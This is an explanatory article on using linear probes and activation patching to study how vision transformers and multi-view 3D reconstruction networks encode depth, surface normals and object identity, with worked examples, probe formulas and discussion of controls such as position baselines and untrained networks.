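# Linear probing and activation patching for spatial and 3D-scene networks

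## What spatial networks compute and what the two tools ask

Linear probing and activation patching are methods for studying the inside of a trained neural network. A network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as an estimate of distance, by computing many intermediate lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a linear formula that researchers fit to the activations to predict a chosen quantity. Activation patching replaces some activations with those the same network computed for a different input, then measures how much the output changes. Researchers have mostly used both methods on language models. Work on spatial networks, which estimate depth, reconstruct scenes from photographs or answer questions about where things are, is newer and has more gaps.

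### The quantities, in one small scene

Suppose a camera looks straight ahead at a cardboard box on a table, with a wall behind it. The front of the box is 1 metre away and the wall is 3 metres away. The origin is at the camera, with x pointing right, y down and z forward.

The *depth* of a pixel is the z-distance to the surface visible there. It is 1 on the front of the box and 3 on the wall. The *surface normal* is the unit vector perpendicular to that surface. It is (0, 0, −1) for both the front of the box and the wall, which face the camera, and (0, −1, 0) for the table top. Depth changes from pixel to pixel across the table top while the normal stays the same, so a network could easily get one quantity right and the other wrong.

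A *pointmap* gives a 3D point for every pixel. Depth and the camera's focal length are enough to compute it for one image. If the focal length is 500 pixels and the front of the box is at depth 1, a pixel on the front of the box, 100 pixels directly right of the image centre, shows the point (100 × 1/500, 0, 1) = (0.2, 0, 1).

Now the camera moves 0.4 metres to the right, without turning, and takes a second photograph. *Camera pose* means position and orientation, so the second pose relative to the first is a shift of (0.4, 0, 0) with no rotation. The same spot on the box now appears 100 pixels to the left of the centre. The spot's pixels in the two photographs form a *correspondence*, meaning that they show the same physical point. A spot on the wall that began 100 pixels left of centre ends up 167 pixels left. The distance a spot moves in the image equals focal length times camera movement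 divided by depth, which gives 200 pixels for the box and 67 for the wall. Anyone who knows the pose and the correspondences can therefore work out depth without knowing anything about boxes.

In a pointmap that both images share, the two matching pixels hold the same entry, (0.2, 0, 1), because every point is in the first camera's coordinates. Computing the second image's entries therefore requires the relative pose as well as the depth. The photographs don't determine the overall scale, because doubling every length in the room, along with the 0.4 metres the camera moves, would leave both pictures unchanged.

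### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current spatial networks are vision transformers or contain one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic design. The network cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map converts into a vector of fixed width (768 numbers in the "Base" model, 1,024 in "Large"). The network then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image, and the result is called a *token*. Many designs also add a few special tokens that correspond to no pixels and collect information.

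The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in Base and 24 in Large. Each layer does two things in turn, attention and a small multi-layer network (an MLP), and each adds its result to what was already there. Leaving out a normalisation step, with *h* for the vectors at all the tokens:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because every step is an addition, the vector at a token after any layer is the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP steps have written so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, gives the equation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the *residual stream*. It argued that layers in language models communicate only through this stream, each reading from it with one linear map and writing back with another. Whatever a layer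 writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

Attention consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head uses linear maps to compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values with those weights and adds a linear function of the average to the token's stream. In effect, the head copies information from tokens whose keys match the query. The MLP works on each token alone, so one image patch can affect another only through attention.

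How much that route matters depends on the task. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained a small vision transformer without attention, and it still classified 69.2% of images correctly in a 100-category test, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary version. Recognising a dog apparently requires little exchange of information between image patches. Measuring the cardboard box's 200-pixel jump does require an exchange, because a token can't measure the jump without information from the second photograph.

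### The kinds of network

Image encoders turn a picture into tokens for other systems to use. The DINO family, including the DINOv2 and DINOv3 versions relevant here, learns without labels. A "student" network takes one altered copy of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on another copy. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Researchers usually freeze such an encoder, meaning they don't update its weights. Because it was trained without depth labels, any depth information in its activations is a by-product.

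Depth estimators such as Depth Anything 2 take one image and output a depth for every pixel. With only one image, they cannot triangulate by matching points across views, so they must rely on regularities in their training data, such as the usual size of a chair or the way floors recede.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from noise in a compressed version of an image and remove the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. They output a picture but no geometry. Vision-language models answer in words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a common design in which a small MLP translates the output of a vision encoder into a form that a pretrained language model can take as input. If someone asks such a model whether the box or the wall is closer, the depth information must pass through the encoder, the MLP and the language model to affect the reply.

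Multi-view transformers are the networks that rebuild a scene from several photographs in a single pass, and they need a closer look.

### Inside a multi-view transformer

*Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (Gaubil, Starý et al., 2025) divides these networks into three stages. First, an encoder processes each image separately. Then two kinds of layers alternate: single-view attention, in which a token reads only tokens of its own image, and cross-view attention, in which it can also read tokens of the other images. Finally, output heads (small networks, unrelated to attention heads) convert the resulting tokens into depth maps, pointmaps or camera poses.

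*DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) began this line of networks. It takes exactly two images and processes both with a shared encoder, followed by two parallel decoders with separate weights. In every decoder block, a token attends to its own image, then to the other image, and then passes through an MLP. Each branch ends in a head that outputs a pointmap and a confidence for every pixel. Both pointmaps are in the first camera's coordinates and correct only up to an unknown scale. The network has no camera output, so pose and correspondences have to be worked out from the pointmaps afterwards, for instance by pairing pixels whose 3D points are nearest to each other. More than two images require a separate alignment step.

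VGGT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes from one to hundreds of images. It adds one camera token and four "register" tokens to each image's tokens. The first image gets its own versions of these added tokens so that the network can use that image's coordinates. The tokens then pass through 24 layers of attention within each image, alternating with 24 layers of attention across all images. A camera head reads the camera tokens, and other heads read the image tokens and produce depth, pointmaps and features for tracking points. Depth and camera together already determine the pointmap, but training on all of these outputs helped. At run time, points computed from the depth and camera outputs are more accurate than those from the pointmap head, so the outputs are not quite consistent with each other.

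*Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops most of this machinery. It uses one DINOv2 transformer, whose early layers attend only within each image and whose later layers alternate between attention within and across images. Its main outputs are a depth map and a ray map, which gives each pixel's line of sight as an origin **t** and a direction **d**. The pixel's 3D point is **t** + depth × **d**. Given a single image, the network works as an ordinary depth estimator.

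| | DUSt3R | VGGT | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's starting weights | CroCoV2, pretrained on pairs of views | DINOv2 | DINOv2 |
| Multi-view layers' starting weights | CroCoV2 | random | DINOv2 |
| Weights of the multi-view layers | separate for each view | same for all views | same for all views |
| Cross-view attention | to the other image only | over all tokens of all images | over all tokens of all images |
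| Geometric outputs | pointmap | pointmap, depth, camera | depth, ray map, camera |

Published accounts differ on where Depth Anything 3 switches to cross-view attention, which can mislead anyone who wants to probe it. In the original paper, Lin and colleagues put the switch after the first two thirds of the layers. Gaubil and colleagues, who worked with the released weights, put it after the first third. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, count eight cross-view layers starting at layer 9, which fits a 24-layer network that switches after layer 8. Checking the model file is safer than relying on the original paper's ratio.

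*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to VGGT trained on 15 times as much labelled data. It starts from DINOv3, keeps only a depth head and a camera head, and gives each image sixteen "scene tokens". In a quarter of the cross-view layers, only these tokens attend across images, so all information passed between two images in those layers goes through sixteen vectors per image.

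### Encoded and used

A probe tests whether information is encoded in a layer's activations, for example whether a simple formula can recover depth from them. Patching tests whether the network uses that information, by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. The network may not use the information a probe recovers, and a toy example is enough to show this. The same holds for linear probes, although *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes a common belief that they in particular reveal features the network uses.

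Imagine a network whose residual stream holds two numbers per token. Its first layer writes the true depth into slot one and the token's height in the image into slot two, from 0 at the top edge to 1 at the bottom. The output head ignores slot one and computes

estimated depth = 3 − 2.5 × (slot two).

A token at the base of the cardboard box has the stream (1.0, 0.8), and the network outputs 3 − 2 = 1 metre, which is correct. Objects low in a picture are often near. But a lamp hanging half a metre from the camera can appear close to the top of the frame. Its token has the stream (0.5, 0.1), and the network outputs 2.75 metres, which is badly wrong.

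A linear probe recovers depth perfectly from slot one of this network, giving 0.5 for the lamp. It can do so at every later layer, because nothing erases slot one. Patching shows that the output depends only on height in the image, which is stored in slot two, and not on depth. Replacing the lamp's slot one with the box's 1.0 leaves the output at 2.75, while replacing its slot two with the box's 0.8 lowers the output to 1.

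Trained networks behave this way too, at least in part. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in one such network 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When comparable networks started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a concern for probing spatial networks, because many start from DINO weights and may inherit what a probe finds.

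The closest spatial parallel is in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026). They rendered scenes in which the farther of two objects sits lower in the picture, and asked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B which was closer. It answered correctly 42.8% of the time, while a linear readout from its activations gave the correct order in 99.0% of the same scenes. Some gap is expected, because only the readout had labelled examples to learn from. Unlike the toy network, this model does not ignore depth altogether. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened the depth signal inside it, accuracy rose to 71.4%. Later layers could therefore respond to the signal, but height in the image apparently had more influence on the answer.

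A claim that a network encodes a property also needs to specify the layer. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) reports that a linear probe for depth in Qwen3-VL's language model has an average error of 0.074 at the first layer and 0.907 at the last.

### Why anyone wants the answers

One reason is to find out why a network fails, because the remedy depends on the cause. A model that never encodes depth probably needs a better encoder or different training data. Those changes might not help a model that encodes depth but relies on height in the image instead. In a stranger case, reported by Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 31% of questions about front and back correctly with the picture and 45% with a blank grey square in its place. Accuracy on the ordinary test could not have revealed this gap, which suggests that the model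 takes in real visual evidence but applies it backwards.

Another purpose is to predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar scenes. Bratulić and colleagues ask whether reconstruction networks have learned something like the geometry of the two photographs above or mostly rely on what scenes usually look like. The relation between movement, jump and depth holds in a doll's house, on the seabed and on Mars, but knowledge of how big boxes usually are does not.

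Some robots act on the outputs of spatial networks. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) describes a robot-control system that uses VGGT's pretrained weights as its backbone. A gripper that relied on the toy network's rule would do well in any test where the objects stood on a table, but it would miss an object on a high shelf.

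## How to train a linear probe for depth, surface normals and object identity

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of a network and comparing the errors. The probes do not affect the network. In the image classifier ResNet-50, probes that predicted the class of a photograph had an error rate of 99% on the raw pixels, 77% halfway through the network and 31% after the last block. The same method can be used for depth, surface normals and object identity with different labels and, for depth and surface normals, a different loss.

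### The procedure

1. Freeze the network. Switch off dropout and other random behaviour, and block the probe's gradients from reaching the network's weights. Otherwise, training the probe would also teach the network about depth.
2. Run each image through the network once and store the activations at every layer. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, did this with a 12-layer vision transformer whose only training was in classifying images. Each photograph yields 13 × 196 × 768 numbers (the embedding and 12 layers, 196 image patches, 768 numbers per token). The 1,449 labelled photographs of the indoor dataset NYU Depth V2 (NYUv2) therefore fill about 11 GB.
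3. Attach a label to each stored vector. Crop and resize the label map exactly as the image, leave out the special tokens, and check that there are as many labels as remaining tokens.
4. Fit the probe on training scenes, and use separate validation scenes to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty on large weights.
5. Measure the error on test scenes that played no part in step 4.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer, with a new probe each time.

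*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) uses a single linear layer as its probe because a linear layer cannot make up for a poor representation, so the score reflects the network's features and not the decoder. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, see no clear reason why a network should encode 3D properties linearly, or at a single layer, so they train a nonlinear probe on several layers at once. This suits testing whether the information is present at all, but makes it harder to tell which layer holds it and how much the probe contributed to the result. With little data, a larger probe can also perform worse. Sanghavi's nonlinear probe had 197,000 parameters and the linear one 769, yet the linear one had the lower test error at every reported layer from the fourth onwards.

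### Formulas and error measures

For depth, let *x* be the activation at one token and *y* the natural logarithm of the depth there. The first step is to standardise each of the numbers in *x*, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that number over the training tokens only:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

*Ridge regression* then finds the weights *w* and bias *b* that minimise, over *N* training tokens,

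(1/N) Σ (w·x̄ + b − y)² + λ‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The bias comes out as the mean of *y*, and the weights have an exact solution:

w = (X̄ᵀX̄/N + λI)⁻¹ X̄ᵀȳ/N

Here the rows of X̄ are the standardised activations and ȳ holds the labels minus their mean. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this solution to predict colour and texture from 1.96 million tokens. The tokens don't all have to be in memory at once, because X̄ᵀX̄ can be computed as a running sum. For 768-dimensional tokens, it is a 768 × 768 matrix however many tokens there are.

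The usual error measures for depth are the root mean squared error (RMSE) in metres, the relative error |predicted − true| / true, and the share of pixels for which the larger of predicted/true and true/predicted is below 1.25. Many layer-by-layer studies give R² instead:

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − mean of y)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe that does only as well as always predicting the test set's mean has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R².

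A normal needs three outputs, which the probe scales to length 1 before comparing them with the true normal *n*:

r = W x̄ + b,  n̂ = r / ‖r‖,  loss = 1 − n̂·n

The error is the angle between the predicted and true normals, arccos(n̂·n). Dividing by length rules out an exact solution, so the probe has to learn by gradient descent. *RegimeVGGT* (2026), which probes the reconstruction network VGGT layer by layer, avoids gradient descent by fitting ridge regression to the normals. El Banani and colleagues keep an angular loss but add a fourth output for uncertainty, because the plain cosine loss can be too harsh in ambiguous regions. They report the root mean squared angle and the share of pixels within 11.25°, 22.5° and 30° of the true normal.

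For object identity, the probe computes one score *s* per object and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

s = W x̄ + b,  p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m),  loss = −ln p_correct

Alain and Bengio point out that this loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The usual measure is accuracy, but if half of all tokens show wall, a probe that always predicts "wall" is right half the time. It is better to compute accuracy for each object class and then average.

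### An invented example

Take an image patch on a ceiling, at a true depth of 3.0 metres, and a network with only three numbers per token. All the values here are made up. The standardised activation is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and the depth probe has weights (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) and bias 0.5:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1.0) + 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.5 = 1.0

The predicted depth is e^1.0 = 2.72 metres, a relative error of 9.4%. The ratio 3.0/2.72 is 1.10, so the prediction passes the 1.25 test.

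The normal probe outputs (0.2, 0.9, 0.3) for a ceiling. The true normal is (0, 1, 0), since the ceiling faces down and y points down. The output has length 0.97, so the cosine of the angle between the two is 0.9/0.97 = 0.93, and the angle is about 22°. This is just within the 22.5° threshold but well outside the 11.25° one.

Suppose the identity probe gives scores of 2 for ceiling, 1 for wall and 0 for lamp. The probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The correct answer is ceiling, so the loss is −ln 0.665 ≈ 0.41.

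### Metres, logarithms, bins or relative depth

When depth labels are in metres, a 10% mistake at 10 metres adds a hundred times as much squared error as a 10% mistake at 1 metre, so distant walls dominate the fit. Using the logarithm of depth makes the two mistakes count equally. Logarithms also suit networks that recover a scene only up to an unknown scale. Doubling every length adds 0.69 to every natural-log label, which the probe's bias can absorb if the scale factor is the same for all scenes.

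Many benchmarks divide depth into bins. *DINOv2* (2023) splits the depth range into 256 equal bins and trains a linear layer to score them. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a similar method, converting the scores to probabilities with a softmax and averaging the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities. El Banani and colleagues use bins from 0 to 10 metres for indoor scenes, and cite evidence that binning predicts depth better than direct regression. A binned probe can also assign probability to two depths when a pixel could belong to either a near or a far surface.

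Both protocols use a more complex probe than ridge regression. They also join the image's class token, a summary vector, to every image patch's token. For tokens of 768 numbers, the probe has 256 × 1,537, or about 393,000, parameters, compared with 769 for ridge regression, and the softmax makes the final depth a nonlinear function of the activation. A low error therefore doesn't show that depth lies along one direction in the patch's own activation. Ridge regression on log depth is a better choice for finding a single direction to use in a later intervention.

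Relative depth discards scale. When El Banani and colleagues trained probes to predict depth in metres on photographs of single objects, the probes mostly learned each object's average distance and did not capture its shape. They therefore rescaled each object's depth to run from 0 at its nearest point to 1 at its farthest. This tests shape better, but it doesn't test whether the network encodes how far away the object is.

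### The coordinate frame for normals

Tilting the camera 30° downwards changes the normal of a table top from (0, −1, 0) to (0, −0.87, −0.5) in the camera's frame, but doesn't change it in a world frame with its vertical axis along gravity. The camera frame is usually the better choice for networks that take one image, because world-frame labels can depend on information that the image lacks. For example, a photograph of a bare wall doesn't show whether the wall faces north or east.

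World labels also make a shortcut easier, since every floor has the same label and a probe only needs to recognise floors. El Banani and colleagues found that probes on some encoders captured little beyond such regularities. These probes' predictions looked blurry but correct on indoor scenes, and were clearly wrong on objects in varied poses.

A world frame is suited to testing whether a network encodes which way is up. A third option, for multi-view transformers, is the frame of the first camera, which DUSt3R uses for its pointmaps. A wall then has the same normal in every photograph, so a probe can test whether tokens from different views encode the same normal.

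### One image patch or a whole object

"Object identity" can mean a category, such as chair, or one particular chair. A softmax probe works for either, but it chooses from a fixed list, so it can't recognise a particular object that wasn't in its training data. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) avoids the list by training a probe to predict whether two image patches belong to the same object. The probe takes a pair of tokens and may be linear or quadratic. A quadratic probe can multiply features of one token by features of the other. Category remains a confound, because if both patches show a chair, the probe can answer correctly from category alone unless the image contains two chairs. The test set should therefore contain many pairs of patches from different objects of the same category.

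A probe can take the token of one image patch or the average over all the tokens of an object. Averaging reduces noise and gives each object one vector, so large objects don't outweigh small ones. But it requires a mask of the object, which already specifies which tokens belong together, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network groups them. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that probes for whether two patches belong to the same object exceed 85% accuracy on encoders such as DINOv2, but link patches of the same object less reliably the farther apart they are, even among objects of equal size. This held for linear, bilinear and multi-layer probes. Averaging over the object would hide this decline, while reporting single-patch results by distance would reveal it.

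### From image patches to pixels

A depth map is much finer than the grid of tokens, so Sanghavi averages the depth within each patch to get one label per token. This is simple, but at edges it produces depths where there is no surface. A patch half on the cardboard box at 1 metre and half on the wall at 3 metres gets the label 2 metres. Using the median, or leaving out patches with a large spread of depths, avoids the problem. Averaged normals also need rescaling to length 1.

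The alternative is to upsample the tokens to pixel resolution. The DINOv2 protocol enlarges the token grid by a factor of four using bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring tokens, and then applies the probe. With ridge regression on log depth, interpolating before or after the probe gives the same result, because both steps are linear and the blending weights sum to one. The order does matter with bins and a softmax. Neither order adds detail, so the predicted depth tends to change gradually from box to wall where the true depth jumps. Some of the error on a pixel-level benchmark therefore comes from the coarse grid, and a fair comparison of networks with different numbers of tokens has to account for this.

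### Where the labels come from

NYUv2's depths come from a Microsoft Kinect depth sensor. Such sensors often fail on glass and shiny surfaces, and many files store a missing reading as 0. If a quarter of the pixels in a patch on a wall 3 metres away are missing, the average with zeros included is 2.25 metres. Zeros also can't be converted to log depth, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The remedy is to mark invalid pixels before resizing, since interpolation spreads the zeros into neighbouring pixels, and to leave them out of the averages, the loss and the test error.

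Surface normals are usually computed from other measurements. *RegimeVGGT* computes them from depth maps, which magnifies noise. With a focal length of 500 pixels, neighbouring pixels on a wall 3 metres away are 6 millimetres apart, so a depth error of 6 millimetres between them tilts the normal by 45°. Fitting a plane to a larger neighbourhood reduces the noise but rounds off corners. El Banani and colleagues generated normals for every image in the object dataset NAVI from accurate 3D models aligned to the photographs.

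Another model can also produce the labels. Its depth maps have no holes, and it can label any photograph, including outdoor scenes beyond the range of an indoor sensor. But the labels include that model's mistakes, and a probe scores higher for reproducing them. This risk is greatest when the labelling model is related to the network being probed. Depth Anything 3 starts from DINOv2's weights, so if it labelled the images for a probe of DINOv2, some of the agreement could come from errors the two networks share. Testing the probe on a few hundred sensor-labelled images would help check for this.

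### Splitting by scene

Two neighbouring image patches on a wall have almost the same depth, normal and appearance, and so do two frames from the same video. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe can score well by memorising that wall. If you pool all tokens and put a random 20% in the test set, the chance that all four neighbours of a test token are also test tokens is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so nearly every test token has a direct neighbour in the training set.

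The main probe in *RegimeVGGT* uses an 80/20 split of pooled tokens from every tenth frame of indoor videos, so its scores may be too high. The paper also reports R² values from leaving out one scene at a time, which are a better guide to performance on new rooms. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* splits by image, with 10,000 photographs on each side. Splitting by image is enough for largely unrelated photographs, but would not be for frames of the same room.

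*Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) fits a separate regression for each image and layer of DINOv3-L to predict depth from all 1,024 numbers per token, and describes no held-out tokens. An NYUv2 photograph at its full 480 by 640 pixels gives only 1,200 tokens, so 1,024 columns of random numbers would reach an R² of about 0.85 on the data used for the fit. The finding that depth becomes more predictable in deeper layers therefore needs to be repeated on unseen images.

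Even with a split by scene, the test data may overlap with what the probe or the network was trained on. El Banani and colleagues train on NAVI photographs of some objects and test on photographs of the same objects in other surroundings, which tests the probe on new backgrounds but not on new shapes. They also note that DINOv2's training images were selected using several benchmark datasets, including NYUv2, so the network may already have seen the same or similar scenes.

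### Reading a curve of error by layer

Plotting the test error of each layer's probe gives a curve. These are the mean absolute errors that Sanghavi reports for depth, converted to metres:

| Layer | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (m) | 1.127 | 1.076 | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.992 |

The depth probe's error falls, stays flat from layer 5 to layer 8, and rises at the end. Layers 5 and 8 perform about equally, with RMSEs only 2 millimetres apart, so the data don't show which layer in that range is best for depth. This weakens Sanghavi's conclusion that local structure emerges two to three layers before depth. That conclusion compares a depth minimum at layer 8 with a probe for object boundaries that did best at layer 5. To judge such gaps, one can resample the test scenes with replacement many times and check whether the same layer consistently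 has the lowest error.

Three quarters of the drop occurs between layers 3 and 4. Sanghavi trained the probes using gradient descent with early stopping, so this sudden drop could be real, or the layer 3 probe could have stopped training too early. Refitting with the exact ridge solution would show which explanation is correct.

The error curve can fall because a layer rearranges information about the picture into a form that a linear map can use, but no layer can add such information, as Alain and Bengio stress. At a single token, the error may also fall because attention has brought in information from elsewhere in the image. The rise at layer 12 doesn't prove that the network has erased depth, since depth may survive in a form that only a nonlinear probe could recover.

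The best layer to probe depends on the quantity. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that, in the 40-layer version of the model, depth probes do best around layer 32, while classification keeps improving towards the end. Layer 32 is only slightly better for depth than the last layer, so the last layer is a reasonable default for someone who only wants good features.

Poor regularisation can change the shape of the curve. *DINOv3* reports that a few values in each token grow extremely large, more so in deeper layers. Without standardisation, ridge regression barely penalises the weights on these values, because even tiny weights have a large effect, and the distortion differs from layer to layer. Standardising each layer separately and tuning its λ on validation scenes fixes this. Values of λ from different studies are hard to compare because some software omits the division by *N*. The λ of 0.001 in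 *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* would be 1,960 in such software.

Leakage between training and test scenes lowers the error at every layer, probably most at layers that preserve the details of particular surfaces, so it can also change which layer has the lowest error. Zeros left in the depth maps raise the error at every layer and can shrink real differences between layers. Choosing the best layer on the test scenes and reporting its error there makes the result look better than it is. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026), which predicts joint angles from images, avoids this with nested cross-validation, selecting the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. The ranking of the networks stayed the same under this procedure. The error values mean little without baselines, such as probes on an untrained network or on image position alone.

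## Controls that show what a probe's success means

A low probe error shows that the probe can predict depth from a network's activations, but the network may still have learned nothing about depth. The low error could have other explanations, each of which needs its own control. A token's position in the image may be enough to predict its depth. A network with random weights may preserve enough of the image for a probe to predict depth. The probe may also have learned the task from its own training labels.

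### A baseline that sees only position

In most indoor photographs, the bottom shows floor close to the camera and the upper part shows walls farther away. Vision transformers add position information to every token at the input, so a probe can predict much of the depth from position alone.

A baseline that predicts depth from position alone, without the activations, shows how much of a probe's success position could explain. Under squared error, the best such baseline predicts the average training depth at each grid position, which means 196 averages for a 14 × 14 grid. A linear function of row and column would be too weak a baseline, because average depth rarely changes at a constant rate from top to bottom.

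Here is an invented example. On unseen scenes, position alone explains 45% of the variance in depth. A probe on an untrained network of the same design explains 50%, and a probe on the trained network explains 85%. Position leaves 55% unexplained, and the trained network accounts for 40 of those 55 points:

(0.85 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.73

The same calculation gives 9% for the untrained network. The trained activations therefore contain information about depth that position doesn't supply and that a linear probe can recover. Most of this information comes from training, since random weights in the same architecture provide little of it.

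Even when a depth probe beats the position baseline, it takes an intervention, such as erasing what the probe found, to establish that the network uses depth. The probe's success also doesn't show that the network works depth out from geometry. A probe on a network that stored only object categories, such as sofa, ceiling and window, would also beat the position baseline, because each kind of object has a usual distance. Adding object category to the baseline would test for this.

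The first 45% is not necessarily an artefact, because the trained network might compute the depth of the floor from its texture and get the same answer that position gives. Photographs from tilted cameras, or rendered scenes with near objects at the top, could separate the two explanations. The 45% also depends on the dataset, and would be close to zero for photographs of a table taken from directly above.

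Subtracting the score for position alone from the score for a probe on activations can even hide a success. Suppose a different network stores only how far each image patch's depth departs from the usual depth at its position, and captures 80% of the variance in those departures. A probe on its activations explains 0.8 × 55 = 44% of the variance in depth, while position alone explains 45%, so the difference is −1 percentage point. A probe that receives both position and activations explains 45 + 44 = 89%.

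Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed this joint comparison for language models in *Conditional probing* (2021). They train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline joined to the activations, then subtract the first score from the second. In ridge regression, the position columns should have no penalty, so that the joint probe starts from the full baseline. In the example above, the joint probe for the trained network could score above 85% if its activations had lost some information about position, so 73% is a lower bound.

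The method can also change a comparison between layers. In the language model ELMo, an ordinary comparison with the input layer gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. When Hewitt and colleagues supplied the input layer to both probes, the gap shrank, with 0.22 bits for the first layer and 0.20 for the second. Much of the apparent decline was a loss of information about the word itself in the second layer. If position becomes harder to read at layer 12, a similar effect could explain part of the rise in depth error that Sanghavi found there.

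### The untrained network

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, but its weights are random. Random weights preserve most of the information in the input, so probes on untrained networks can do surprisingly well. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained layer running on the same word vectors. Linear probes for part of speech scored 96.6% on the trained layer and 96.3% on the untrained one.

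In Sanghavi's depth experiment, the untrained vision transformer had an error of about 1.07 metres at every layer, while the trained one reached 0.875 metres at its best layer. These rounded figures give an improvement of 18%, although the paper reports 23%. At layer 3, the trained network had no advantage over random weights. Sanghavi attributes the improvement in later layers to scene-specific cues, such as the size of furniture, beyond the link between position and depth. The comparison suggests that training helps, but it doesn't identify the cues.

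Spatial networks that start from pretrained weights need another control. Depth Anything 3, for example, starts from DINOv2, so comparing it with a randomly initialized network measures the combined effect of DINOv2's training and the geometric training that followed. Probing the original DINOv2 weights as well would show what the geometric training added.

### When random features are enough

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that even a simple probe's success is weak evidence, because a large enough set of random features lets a linear probe succeed. Suppose there are *k* target quantities, each a sufficiently smooth function of the image. Let *K* bound the size of the random features and *R* measure how complicated the targets are. If the number of features *d* satisfies

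d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, some linear readout has a mean squared error of at most ε. The proof writes each target as an average over random features, and the error of such an average shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*. Whether the 768 numbers in a typical activation are enough is a question for experiment.

A successful probe is therefore compatible with two very different networks. In a "linear world model", the activations are mostly a linear function of the targets. In a "kernel machine", the targets can be read out linearly but account for little of the variation in the activations. The ordinary, forward test predicts the targets *z* from the activations *f* and can't tell these apart. The reverse test predicts the activations from the targets:

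reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖f − mean of f‖²

Here *W* and μ are the best-fitting weights and bias. If an activation has 768 numbers, of which 12 are the targets and the other 756 are unrelated to them but have the same variance, the forward R² is 1 and the reverse R² is 12/768, or 1.6%.

The reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that the targets explain. It can't exceed the share explained by the same number of leading principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report it as a fraction of this ceiling. Two further tests check whether the leading components are linear in the targets (spectral concentration) and whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another.

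In a simulation with two target coordinates and networks 1,024 units wide, the forward R² was 1.000 for both trained and random networks. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for random networks, 0.78 after training, and 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights.

The main experiment used computer-drawn scenes of four people and two animals. The targets were the sideways and depth coordinates of each figure, 12 numbers in all, not the depth of each image patch. The same layouts came in an underwater and a Wild West style, with 10,000 scenes of each. These are the results for the summary token of DINOv3-B/16, averaged over the two styles:

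| | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when moved to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Tuning the penalty by cross-validation reduced the forward gap from 0.55 to 0.25, so more than half of the apparent benefit of pretraining came from how the probe was fitted. The untrained activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a readout from them needs larger weights, which a fixed penalty of 1 suppresses much more strongly. Standardising the activations and tuning the penalty separately for each network prevents this, as it does for layers.

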